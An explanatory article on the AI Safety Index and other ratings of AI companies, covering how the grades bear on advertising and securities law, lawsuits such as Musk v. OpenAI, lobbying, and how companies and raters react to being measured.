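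By this reasoning, Anthropic could call itself "committed to safety" with little legal risk. If it added "as independent experts confirm", a court could compare the claim with what the experts wrote. In Castrol v. Quaker State (1992), another appeals court held that when an advertiser claims that tests prove its product superior, a competitor can win by showing that the tests don't prove it, without having to show that the product is worse. A court might not apply the same rule to the Index, which is a set of expert judgements rather than a product test, but the principle is similar to the test for whether a rating has been misused.

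Quoting someone else doesn't remove an advertiser's responsibility. The Commission's guides on endorsements warn advertisers not to use an endorsement for a claim that would be deceptive if they made it themselves, or to reword it in a way that distorts the endorser's opinion. Here is how these rules would probably apply to some hypothetical advertisements:

| What Anthropic might write | Misuse? | Likely legal position |
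|---|---|---|
| "We care about safety" | No, it cites no score | Puffery |
| "First of nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, with a C+" | No | Specific and true |
| "Independent experts rank us first for safety" | Yes, it hides the C+ and the number of companies | Specific, and a court could find it misleading |
| "Independent experts call Claude the safest AI" | Yes, the panel graded companies and not models | Specific and false |

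Securities law makes a similar distinction between general and specific claims. Investors can sue over a false or misleading statement if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Courts often dismiss complaints about general statements such as "safety is our priority", but specific figures are riskier. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's safety claims, including an injury rate that it had presented as better than the industry average. In 2012 a federal court allowed the case to proceed.

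Anthropic's description of the trust's power to elect directors is a specific claim, while its statement that its structure is consistent with a commitment to safety is closer to general praise. Quoting the Index in a prospectus could also be difficult, because a company that quotes an expert's opinion there may have to file the expert's written consent, and the expert can then become liable for errors in the quoted material. The Index's volunteer reviewers would have little reason to accept that risk, so a company might leave out even a flattering grade.

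A company with a poor grade takes less legal risk by not mentioning it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue over pure silence under the main rule against securities fraud, although they can sue over half-truths. SpaceX, which owns xAI, therefore generally wouldn't violate that rule by leaving xAI's F out of its communications with investors. But if it told them that outside experts had endorsed xAI's safety practices, omitting the F could make that statement misleading.

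## How are the scores used in court and in lobbying?

Ratings have played little visible role in court so far. In Musk v. OpenAI, the most prominent trial in which AI rivals attacked each other's safety records, apparently nobody cited one. Lawyers suing over chatbots rely instead on the companies' own documents, former employees and studies of the products. The ratings matter more in politics, where the Future of Life Institute uses low grades to argue for regulation. One of its indicators covers how companies respond to proposed safety laws, so a company that lobbies against a bill can slightly lower its own grade, which the bill's supporters then cite.

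### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned the nonprofit mission he had helped to fund. The trial opened in a federal court in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, with Musk as the first witness. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he told the jury AI could be stopped from "killing us all" only if nobody in charge of it hoped to profit from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is also a for-profit company. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about AI's dangers when someone else was in control, but didn't dispute the dangers themselves.

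Musk tried to keep evidence about xAI out of the OpenAI trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI to ask about his financial motive because he was seeking billions of dollars that he could use to compete with OpenAI (Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says*). Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) lists his failure to keep out xAI's safety record as one of the stumbles.

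The jury seems to have heard little about that record in the first days. Savitt asked Musk about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card. Musk replied, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes similar documents. Savitt also suggested that xAI had trained its Grok chatbot on racist and sexist material. But when Axios reported on Musk's testimony, nobody had yet mentioned the sexual images of real people that Grok had produced.

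Musk's side had better evidence about OpenAI than raters do, because it could question former insiders under oath. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports testimony from a former board member and from Rosie Campbell, who left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded her team. They said OpenAI's push to sell products had compromised its commitment to safety. Musk's lawyers also used testimony from former OpenAI leaders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

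The judge in Musk's case against OpenAI kept the wider argument about AI safety out of the trial. She told the lawyers that the case was not about the dangers of AI, Fortune reported, though she thought a federal court might hold a trial on that subject someday. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo wanted to show the jury a slide on catastrophic risk while Stuart Russell, who also grades companies for the AI Safety Index, was testifying. Molo argued that the judge had only barred Russell from putting a number on the likelihood of extinction. Piedmont Exedra reports that she then ruled out the subject altogether because the case was about breach of charitable trust. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* concluded that Musk needed evidence that OpenAI had "crossed a legal line", not just a warning about the industry's incentives.

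Court reports by the AP, Axios and Piedmont Exedra don't mention either side offering a published rating. A full transcript might contain a passing reference that reporters left out, but the judge's ruling made one unlikely. A rating could also have embarrassed both sides. In the latest edition of the Index at the time, OpenAI had a D for existential safety, and xAI's overall score was about half of OpenAI's.

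The Future of Life Institute was indirectly connected to the trial through a 2023 open letter it had published, which called for a pause in the development of giant AI models. Savitt brought up the letter in cross-examination, and Musk had signed it at about the time he founded xAI, according to Robertson's live coverage for The Verge. The Institute later used the trial as evidence for its own rating. In xAI's entry for openness about extreme risks, its July 2026 grading sheet quotes Musk's warning to the jurors that AI "could kill us all."

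The jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and he promised to appeal (Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*). Because they didn't decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, the verdict doesn't show that OpenAI is safe, or safer than xAI.

### What plaintiffs cite instead of ratings

Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) suggests that lawsuits over chatbots may set safety standards before Congress does. Most of these suits concern a specific product and a specific injury. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), for example, a relative of someone who died brings seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. A safety grade for the whole company is only loosely related to any of these claims.

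Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer protection law. In the 171 paragraphs before its legal claims, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) cites dozens of studies and news reports but no rating of AI companies. It cites advice from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children, that nobody under 18 should use chatbots for companionship. It also cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers and received dangerous advice from ChatGPT. This research helps Florida more than a company grade would because it concerns the product and the people the state wants to protect.

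Florida's lawyers cite the Future of Life Institute's website, but only for a remark that Altman made in 2015. They were probably sensible to leave out the Index, because OpenAI had come second of eight companies in the latest edition, with a C+, and could have cited that result in its defence.

The complaint's most serious allegations about safety testing come from news reports based on accounts from former employees. Florida alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google, and tested it for a week instead of the months it needed. OpenAI's safety framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems. If the allegation is true, a rater reading the framework would not have learned that the testing was rushed.

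In January 2026 a woman sued xAI over sexual deepfakes, on behalf of herself and others in her position. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2026) accuses xAI of falling below industry standards. To establish those standards, her lawyers cite documents such as OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o and Google's model card for its Imagen 4 image generator. They allege that both companies filter sexual and abusive material out of their training data and that xAI did not. Her lawyers compare companies much as a rater does, but only for one kind of product and one kind of harm.

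The same complaint quotes Grok's system prompt, which told the model it had "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless its core policies said otherwise. The lawyers could quote it because xAI publishes its system prompts, which earns credit in the Index. According to the complaint, OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs, so the plaintiff had to rely on reports of their contents.

A lawsuit in Hawaii came closer to testing a company's general safety record in court. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. Hunt's Scientific American article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, relies on commitments that OpenAI allegedly abandoned, including a promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety research.

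In September 2025, the judge in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii) dismissed the case but let Hunt amend most of the claims. She explained that Hunt had described only possible future harms, which would affect other residents just as much. She quoted an earlier ruling against people who had sued over AI's risks to humanity, in which the court reminded them that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

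A bad grade wouldn't have solved Hunt's problem, because it doesn't show that a company has injured anyone in particular. The judge also found that Hunt hadn't explained how banning OpenAI would reduce the risk if similar companies could continue to operate in Hawaii. A rating that grades the whole industry as inadequate and ranks OpenAI near the top supports that objection, so it might even have helped OpenAI.

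There doesn't appear to be a securities suit based on a safety grade either. Such a suit would be more likely if a company had quoted its grade to investors, because they could then allege that the quotation helped deceive them.

### Getting a rating before a jury

Suppose a man follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice in March 2026 and is badly hurt. He sues the developer for negligence in a federal court and wants to show the jury that it got an F in the July 2026 Index. (State courts, where Carrier and Florida filed their suits, have their own rules of evidence, but most are similar.)

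A user suing a developer over medical advice from its model would have to show that the developer's F for safety is relevant, meaning that it makes some fact that matters to the case more or less likely. This is a low bar, but the fact here is whether the developer took reasonable care over medical advice, and the F also reflects whistleblowing, watermarking and preparations for superhuman AI. A low grade for risk assessment would be more relevant, though it might concern a newer model than the one that gave the advice.

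The grade is also hearsay if the plaintiff offers it to prove that the developer's practices were bad, because the reviewers made their judgement outside the court and the developer can't cross-examine them. He could instead offer it to show that the developer had been warned, which can matter when a jury decides whether a company should have alerted its customers or whether to punish it with extra damages. A company that answered the Institute's survey or commented on its grade would find it hard to deny knowing about the criticism. A judge who admits the grade for this purpose would normally tell the jury to treat it only as a warning, not as proof that the criticism was right.

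A company's own statements are generally exempt from the hearsay rule when its opponent offers them as evidence. This helps explain why plaintiffs cite system cards and safety frameworks directly rather than through a rater's report.

A plaintiff could avoid the hearsay problem by calling one of the Index's reviewers as an expert witness, but would then have to persuade the judge that the reviewer's method was reliable and reliably applied. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, federal judges have considered, among other things, whether a method has been tested, what its error rate is and whether standards control how experts apply it. The Index would do poorly on these questions because reviewers choose their own weights and outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from confidential grades. SaferAI's ratings would do better because SaferAI uses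 fixed criteria and publishes its reasons, but the ratings cover only what a company has written in its framework.

The developer could also object that the grade repeats the plaintiff's accusation. The Index's indicator on major incidents includes harms "allegedly caused" by a company's products. If reviewers had lowered the developer's grade because of this man's injury, the jury might treat that grade as independent support for his story.

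A judge can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Jurors know what an F means at school and could easily treat it as a verdict on the company. Correcting that impression would take a long explanation of six domains, most of them unrelated to the injury. A judge would therefore have good reason to exclude the grade, though an expert could still testify about the developer's tests and how they compare with those of other companies.

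Companies would have similar trouble using a good rank in their defence. US courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios, but the appeals court still held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what is prudent. The Index's reviewers make much the same criticism of AI companies. Anthropic's rank of first among nine companies would not by itself prove that it had been careful enough.

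### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Well before the trial, OpenAI used its dispute with Musk to demand documents from nonprofit groups that had criticised it. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received two subpoenas in early August 2025, one for the organisation and one for himself. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that at least seven groups received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō and the Future of Life Institute.

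OpenAI was therefore demanding information from an organisation that grades it. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, also sits on the Index's panel.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of the litigation. According to The Decoder, he said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He described delivery by a sheriff's deputy as standard procedure. OpenAI continued to accuse Musk of unfair tactics, and in April 2026 it asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026).

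Calvin accused OpenAI of intimidation. Encode was campaigning at the time for Senate Bill 53, California's law on safety frameworks. In a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena demanding the group's communications with journalists and others. The Decoder reported that Revanur called any suggestion of a hidden motive "false and a distraction".

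OpenAI had some reason to ask the Future of Life Institute about Musk, a past donor and adviser. A defendant who believes a competitor is behind a campaign against it can fairly ask who funds the campaigners. But OpenAI didn't need a small nonprofit's communications with journalists to find that out. Such broad demands are harder to defend and could deter groups without lawyers from criticising the company.

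The dispute doesn't appear to have lowered OpenAI's grade. Its score rose from 2.10 to 2.31 in the next edition of the Index, published four months after Calvin received the subpoenas. The Institute also gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on Senate Bill 53, listing it in the grading sheet as having "No public stance" on the bill. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards. Encode disputes this, and Calvin says he laughed out loud at OpenAI's claim to have worked to improve the bill. None of this shows how Revanur or any other reviewer graded the company, and a note about the subpoenas beside the grade would let readers judge for themselves.

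### Grades in arguments about regulation

It is hard to find a bill, hearing witness or campaign advertisement that quotes a company's grade. The clearest political use of the Index comes from the Future of Life Institute itself, whose chair, Max Tegmark, blamed the low marks of December 2025 on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). Axios drew a similar conclusion from the July 2026 edition, reporting that the companies' voluntary safety system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

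Opponents of regulation can argue that the low grades reflect only the rater's preferences, because an organisation that campaigns for strict laws chose the indicators and the reviewers. This is a good reason to check the standards, but it doesn't show that they're wrong. To show that, an opponent would have to identify something the panel demanded that a careful company could reasonably refuse to do.

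Supporters of regulation also need evidence that a law would improve the grades. The grades don't provide it, even if they are right. Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has the most comprehensive AI law. The Institute calls this "European dissonance". The example is weak evidence against regulation, because some of the law's compliance deadlines were still approaching, but it supports regulation even less.

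China offers a slightly better test because its companies already have to follow binding national rules. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D-, and the Institute attributes their ratings largely to the regulatory environment rather than to leadership by the companies. That suggests that laws can raise a company's grade, but only a little when the company does no more than the law requires.

A lobbyist could even cite the grades as proof that voluntary measures work and that companies should be left alone. Four of the six companies in the first edition of the Index scored higher in July 2026 than in December 2024, and OpenAI's score rose by almost a full point. The argument would be weak, because the Institute changed its indicators after the first edition, which is also when the leading companies' scores rose most.

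The companies' written commitments are better evidence for either side than the letter grades. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of the four frameworks that the Institute says weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause. A legislator who wants to show that companies abandon voluntary promises can cite those changes without defending the Index's weights or its choice of reviewers.

The raters' limits are also an argument for laws that require independent safety audits, regardless of the exact grade each company deserves. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it, and SaferAI can't find out whether companies keep their commitments. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed Senate Bill 315, which would require independent auditors to check the safety practices of frontier AI developers. Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm, describes this as the first such requirement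 in the United States and contrasts it with reliance on self-reporting.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that some large companies exaggerate existential risks to win rules that would entrench their market power and shut out smaller competitors. Anthropic fits part of this description, because it ranks first in the Index, supports several safety laws and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that plans to back 30 to 50 candidates. Its support for those laws may be sincere and still benefit its business. Mensch also has an interest, since stricter rules could raise Mistral's costs.

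On the other side, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz co-founded Leading the Future, a political committee that has raised more than $125 million. The Institute says the committee opposes "burdensome regulation", including mandatory safety testing before release, and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund any such committee. In its evidence on the two groups, the Institute doesn't mention either using safety grades in its campaigns.

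### When opposing a bill lowers the grade

The Institute collected that evidence for an indicator called "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", one of the ten on information sharing. It defines the indicator neutrally, as a company's involvement in shaping or responding to safety laws, but in explaining why this matters it favors companies that are "raising the bar for sensible protections". A company that lobbied against every bill would therefore meet the definition, but the reviewers would presumably not approve.

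The table summarises what the July 2026 grading sheet records for the five American companies. Senate Bill 1047 was a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The federal proposals would have overridden state AI laws.

| Company | California SB 1047 (2024) | California SB 53 (2025) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Overriding state laws | Information sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
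| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed | B+ |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No public stance | Endorsed | Supported | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Opposed | Industry group opposed | Industry group opposed | Called for federal leadership | B- |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Industry group opposed | Supported | D+ |
| xAI | Musk supported | No public stance | No public stance | No public stance | D |

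Some of these entries are weak evidence about the companies. The Institute records that the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the Illinois bill and that Google and Meta are members, but either company could have led the opposition or only paid its membership fee. The sheet also lists Brockman's political committee under OpenAI, although it includes the company's denial that it funds such groups directly.

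Opposing a bill isn't necessarily a sign of poor safety either. OpenAI argued that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Anthropic also warned against a patchwork when it endorsed Senate Bill 53, and said it would prefer federal rules. Opposition has also come from people who don't sell AI models, such as California's governor, who vetoed Senate Bill 1047.

It's still reasonable to consider lobbying, because a company that promises to test its models thoroughly while lobbying against a law that would require it to do so gives outsiders some reason to doubt the promise. The Institute therefore advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments. But it is partly circular for campaigners to use the resulting grade to argue for the same laws. If Google DeepMind's grade falls because it opposed a bill, supporters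 who cite the lower grade to show that the bill is necessary are partly using the company's opposition as evidence for the bill.

This indicator has little effect on a company's overall score. If all ten indicators in the domain count equally, it makes up a sixtieth of the total. Even if the reviewers gave Google DeepMind no credit for it, dropping it would raise the company's score by only about 0.05, from 2.01 to 2.06, which is still a C. OpenAI was closer to a grade boundary, so improving from a C to a B+ on policy engagement alone would have been just enough to raise its overall grade to a C+.

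The indicator also can't explain why the grades are so low in general. Without the whole information sharing domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all have scored lower in July 2026, with Google DeepMind falling to a C-, and no company's score would have risen noticeably. The companies' records on the bills don't closely match their grades either. Google DeepMind has opposed the bills more consistently than OpenAI but got the same B-, while xAI got a D without opposing any of them.

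Supporters of a bill therefore don't misuse a company's overall grade merely by citing it without mentioning this indicator, because the indicator would rarely change how anyone reads the grade. Citing Meta's D+ for information sharing in support of the Illinois bill would be different, because part of the evidence for that grade is Meta's record on safety laws, including its industry group's opposition to the same bill. A legislator would need to know this to judge how much the grade adds to the argument.

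## How does being rated change the companies and the ratings?

Ratings have probably led AI companies to publish more, but there is little direct evidence that a rating has changed how a company builds or tests its models. The best candidate for a direct effect is a whistleblowing policy that Anthropic published after the Future of Life Institute asked for one. New laws are a simpler explanation for most recent changes to safety frameworks. Rating companies also affects the raters, because raters depend on the companies' cooperation and have to choose between keeping their indicators stable and making them hard to game.

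### How a score loses its meaning

Reactivity is a change in people's behaviour caused by being measured. Raters want some reactivity, since they hope companies will respond to a low score by improving their safety. It becomes a problem when a company can raise its score more easily than it can improve its safety.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to steer the economy. At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that as people rely more on an indicator to make decisions, the pressure to corrupt it grows and it increasingly distorts the activity it was meant to monitor.

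A published safety policy can become weaker evidence that a company is careful, even if every policy is accurate. Suppose eight of ten careful AI companies publish a policy, but only two of ten careless ones do. A company with a policy then has an 80% chance of being careful. If customers start asking for a policy, all ten careful companies might publish one, along with eight of the careless ones. The chance that a company with a policy is careful would then fall to 56%.

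### Law schools

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools every year. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder have studied the effects since 2003 and have interviewed more than 200 deans, other administrators and students, according to the University of Iowa's Obermann Center (2013).

They found that some schools had shifted scholarship money from applicants who needed it to those with high test scores. Others admitted weaker applicants as part-time students, whose test scores the magazine didn't count at the time, or gave their own graduates temporary jobs to raise their employment rates. *Rating the rankings* (2009) attributes this to competition for rank, since one school can rise only if another falls. Schools therefore spend heavily on improving their numbers, whether or not this improves the education.

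ScienceGuide's *Hoe werken internationale rankings nu echt?* describes two mechanisms from Sauder and Espeland's research on law school rankings. One is self-fulfilling prophecy. The magazine that publishes the rankings asks academics and lawyers to judge schools' reputations, and people who know little about a school may rely on its previous rank. The other is commensuration, which turns very different qualities into a single number, so that small differences look precise and important. *The discipline of rankings*, also by Sauder and Espeland, argues that schools couldn't shield themselves from the pressure of rankings, partly because the rankings changed how people saw legal education.

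The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened their rules on employment figures, so a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one at a law firm. Sauder doubted this would end the problem and called it "a continual game" in *Engines of anxiety* (2016), an article about the pair's book.

Interviews are good evidence of why deans made these choices. They can't show how much the teaching suffered, because the researchers had no independent measure of its quality to compare with the rankings.

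### Nursing homes

Research on American nursing homes comes closer to such a comparison. The federal agency that runs Medicare gives each home one to five stars. It starts with inspection results, then adds or removes stars for staffing and quality of care. For years, homes reported their own staffing and quality data.

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, studied 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. The share with four or five stars for self-reported quality rose from about 40% to 60%, while the spread of inspection ratings stayed the same. The unchanged spread is weak evidence that inspected quality did not improve. *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* explains that inspection stars depend on a home's rank within its state, so their spread would have stayed much the same even if every home had improved.

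Other results are harder to dismiss. Self-reported ratings had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the same year's inspection ratings, and a slightly negative correlation with the next year's. Han and colleagues also counted complaints from patients. Among homes with four stars overall, those with two stars from inspectors averaged 8.4 complaints, and those with five averaged 2.2. The inspection ratings and complaint counts agree partly because the ratings already took some of the same complaints into account. The researchers had reason to suspect some records, and they used a statistical model to identify about 6% of these as likely cases of inflation.

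*Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) matched nursing homes' reports with hospital records for 2011 to 2017. The homes had reported only 60% of the falls that put long-term residents in hospital with major injuries. Homes that reported fewer than half of these falls had better quality ratings than homes that reported more than 80% (3.69 stars versus 3.52), but worse inspection ratings (2.69 versus 2.84).

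Pressure ulcers did not fit this pattern, because homes that under-reported them also had slightly better ratings from inspectors. The study does not show that the homes under-reported on purpose or because of the star ratings.

Public ratings also led to better care in nursing homes. *Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* cites studies in which homes used physical restraints less and residents' pain and mobility improved, largely because of steps the homes had taken. The review also lists lower use of antipsychotic drugs as an improvement, but *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* gives a reason to doubt how large it was. In a survey the review cites, administrators' response to their first report card depended on whether they thought the scores were valid.

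The stakes were high for these nursing homes. In California, a home with three stars made an average profit of $10.44 per patient per day, compared with $16.88 for a home with five. AI companies don't yet face comparable stakes, so Campbell's law predicts only mild distortion of their ratings so far, and more if large customers or governments begin to rely on them.

### Meta's rise to fourth place

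Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and its score rose from 1.10 to 1.32. It would have finished fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, both fell below 0.9.

The Future of Life Institute credits Meta with publishing a more detailed safety framework in April 2026. The reviewers praised its account of how AI could cause serious harm but criticised the framework for narrowing the risks it covers, not disclosing thresholds and giving the board no power over releases. Meta's grade for its framework rose from D+ to C-.

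There is some evidence that Meta also changed its practices. The panel found that it had done more internal and external testing, and its bug bounty programme now covers catastrophic risks. Its grade for risk assessment rose from D to D+, though some of the apparent improvement may have been fuller reporting rather than more testing. Its grade for current harms, the domain that comes closest to measuring outcomes, fell from D+ to D-.

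Meta also answered the Institute's survey, which it had not done for either 2025 edition. With equal weights, answering could account for up to 0.07 points of Meta's 0.22-point gain.

### Why Anthropic's score hardly moved

Anthropic scored 2.64 in July 2025 and 2.66 a year later. Between those dates, it replaced its commitment to pause development on its own with a weaker one that depends on what competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic's grades changed as follows:

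| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | A- | A- | B+ |
| Overall score | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |

Averaging explains part of this. Suppose four reviewers graded Anthropic's framework and two of them lowered its grade by a full letter because of the pause commitment. The domain score would fall by 0.5, but the overall score would fall by only about 0.08, and a one-step rise in each of two other domains would more than offset that. Even an F for the framework would have left Anthropic with about 2.2 overall, still a C.

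But averaging can't explain why the grade for the framework itself rose. That grade covers more than the promise to pause. Reviewers credited Anthropic with detailed definitions and risk tiers, an officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of its risk reports. They could also consider a newer document, the company's Frontier Compliance Framework. A company can therefore earn a better grade with longer, more detailed documents even if their most important promise is weaker.

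The same thing happened at Meta. Three companies rewrote their frameworks between the last two editions, and the panel criticised all three for backing away from pausing. Only Google DeepMind's grade for its framework fell, from C+ to C.

The Index has no indicator for whether a company has kept its earlier promises. That is defensible, because an average of 37 indicators shouldn't change much because of a single sentence, and a pledge that a company would abandon under pressure may not have been worth much. Anthropic also added a safeguard by requiring its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to proceed in which a comparison with competitors plays a major role. Still, someone who followed only Anthropic's overall score would not have known that anything important had changed.

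Earlier grades might also influence later ones, as they do in law-school rankings. Six of the seven reviewers had graded before, and some of the evidence they received repeated material from the previous edition. Scores could therefore change less than the companies' practices do. The effect can't be very strong, though, because xAI lost almost half its score in a single edition.

### What xAI's silence cost

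xAI had been one of only three companies, out of seven, to answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition, when Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not. It answered again that autumn but not in 2026, and its grade fell from D to F.

xAI's score of 0.65 was 0.05 short of a D-. By the same calculation as for Meta, answering the survey could have been enough to avoid the F. Not answering probably lowered xAI's score by more than that, because almost half the survey is about whistleblowing, and xAI's governance grade also fell from D to F. But the missing answers don't explain the whole drop, because the reviewers also cited serious problems unrelated to the survey, such as sexual images of real people made with Grok and the lack of any tests of whether xAI's models could automate AI research.

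Neither the Institute nor Axios reports why xAI stopped answering. It had answered for two editions and received a D both times, so it may have decided that cooperating brought little benefit. If companies with poor grades tend to withdraw, raters will have less information about the companies they worry about most.

Yale Law School stopped supplying data for the *U.S. News* rankings in November 2022, and many other law schools followed. The magazine kept ranking them using public data, and Yale stayed in first place, tied with Stanford. Law schools have to publish much of the data that the magazine needs, so Yale gave up little by withdrawing. AI companies publish much less about how they treat whistleblowers, so reviewers have little to grade when a company doesn't answer their questions.

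### Did a rating ever change a policy?

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, which rates the companies, has made the clearest claim that being rated changed them. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark has an interest in believing this and gave no example. As evidence that the companies care, he pointed out that more than half of them had taken part. Three of seven answered in July 2025, five of eight in December 2025 and five of nine in 2026, so the share rose clearly and then fell slightly.

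Another approach is to compare what the Institute asked for with what companies then did:

| What the Institute asked for | What the company had done by June 2026 | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: publish its full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Published its policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework | New whistleblower rules in California; OpenAI's earlier example |
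| xAI: strengthen its draft framework and publish its tests (July 2025) | Published a final framework and a Grok 4 model card in August 2025 | Criticism of the Grok 4 release; the draft had left details for a later version |
| Meta: answer the survey (December 2025) | Answered it | New leadership |
| Google DeepMind: publish its full whistleblowing policy (July 2025) | Had not done so | – |
| Z.ai: publish the framework it promised in Seoul (July 2025) | Had not done so | – |

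Anthropic's whistleblowing policy is the most convincing case of a company changing in response to a rating. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to publish the policy and reported in December 2025 that the company had promised to do so. Anthropic then published at least part of it, but still describes its broader whistleblowing policy as internal. OpenAI had published its policy earlier, but only after journalists revealed its restrictive non-disparagement clauses, so press coverage can have the same effect as a rating.

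Raters can also change a policy through advice rather than scores, as SaferAI did when it helped G42 write its framework.

### Telling ratings apart from laws

The first safety frameworks predate both the main ratings that grade them and any law requiring them. Most recent revisions came as California's Senate Bill 53 took effect and European deadlines approached. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to those deadlines.

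The wording of some documents supports this explanation. The figures in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, match the definition of a catastrophic risk in California's law. In its survey answers, Meta said it was developing ways for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risks. The same phrase appears in the law's section on whistleblowers. Raters gave credit for these documents, but the companies' lawyers evidently worked from the law.

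Z.ai's record also suggests that ratings alone have limited power. The Index has graded the company in all four editions and repeatedly asked it to publish a framework, but Z.ai has not done so.

A change that a rater requested and no law required would be better evidence of a rating's influence. Publishing a whistleblowing policy comes close, since California requires large developers to give staff a way to report dangers anonymously but doesn't require them to publish the policy. Answering the survey also meets that standard, but it matters much less for safety.

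### What the raters need from companies

The Future of Life Institute depends on companies to answer questions that public documents don't cover, and companies can skip any question. In 2026, Google DeepMind and Z.ai replied that nothing had changed since the previous year and skipped the entire section on whistleblowing.

A rater in this position has a reason to be generous to companies that cooperate. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed completing its survey as the first item of recent progress at both Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But there's little sign that cooperation has made the Institute more lenient on anything else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered the survey in 2026 and scored slightly lower than before. The Institute also seems unafraid of losing access, since it told OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the company's safety advisers.

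The Institute's advice has become more demanding. In July 2025 it listed ways for companies to improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". Of the 19 suggestions for individual companies, 14 were at least partly about publishing something, being more open or improving a written policy. Many of these would help outsiders, but a company could follow some without making its models safer. By July 2026 the recommendations included restoring pause commitments and setting measurable thresholds, which would constrain a company much more if it kept to them.

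A rater's advice also makes a company's next score harder to interpret. If the grade rises after the company follows the advice, the increase shows that the company made the suggested changes, but not that those changes reduced risk. Publishing the advice at least gives every company the same chance to use it.

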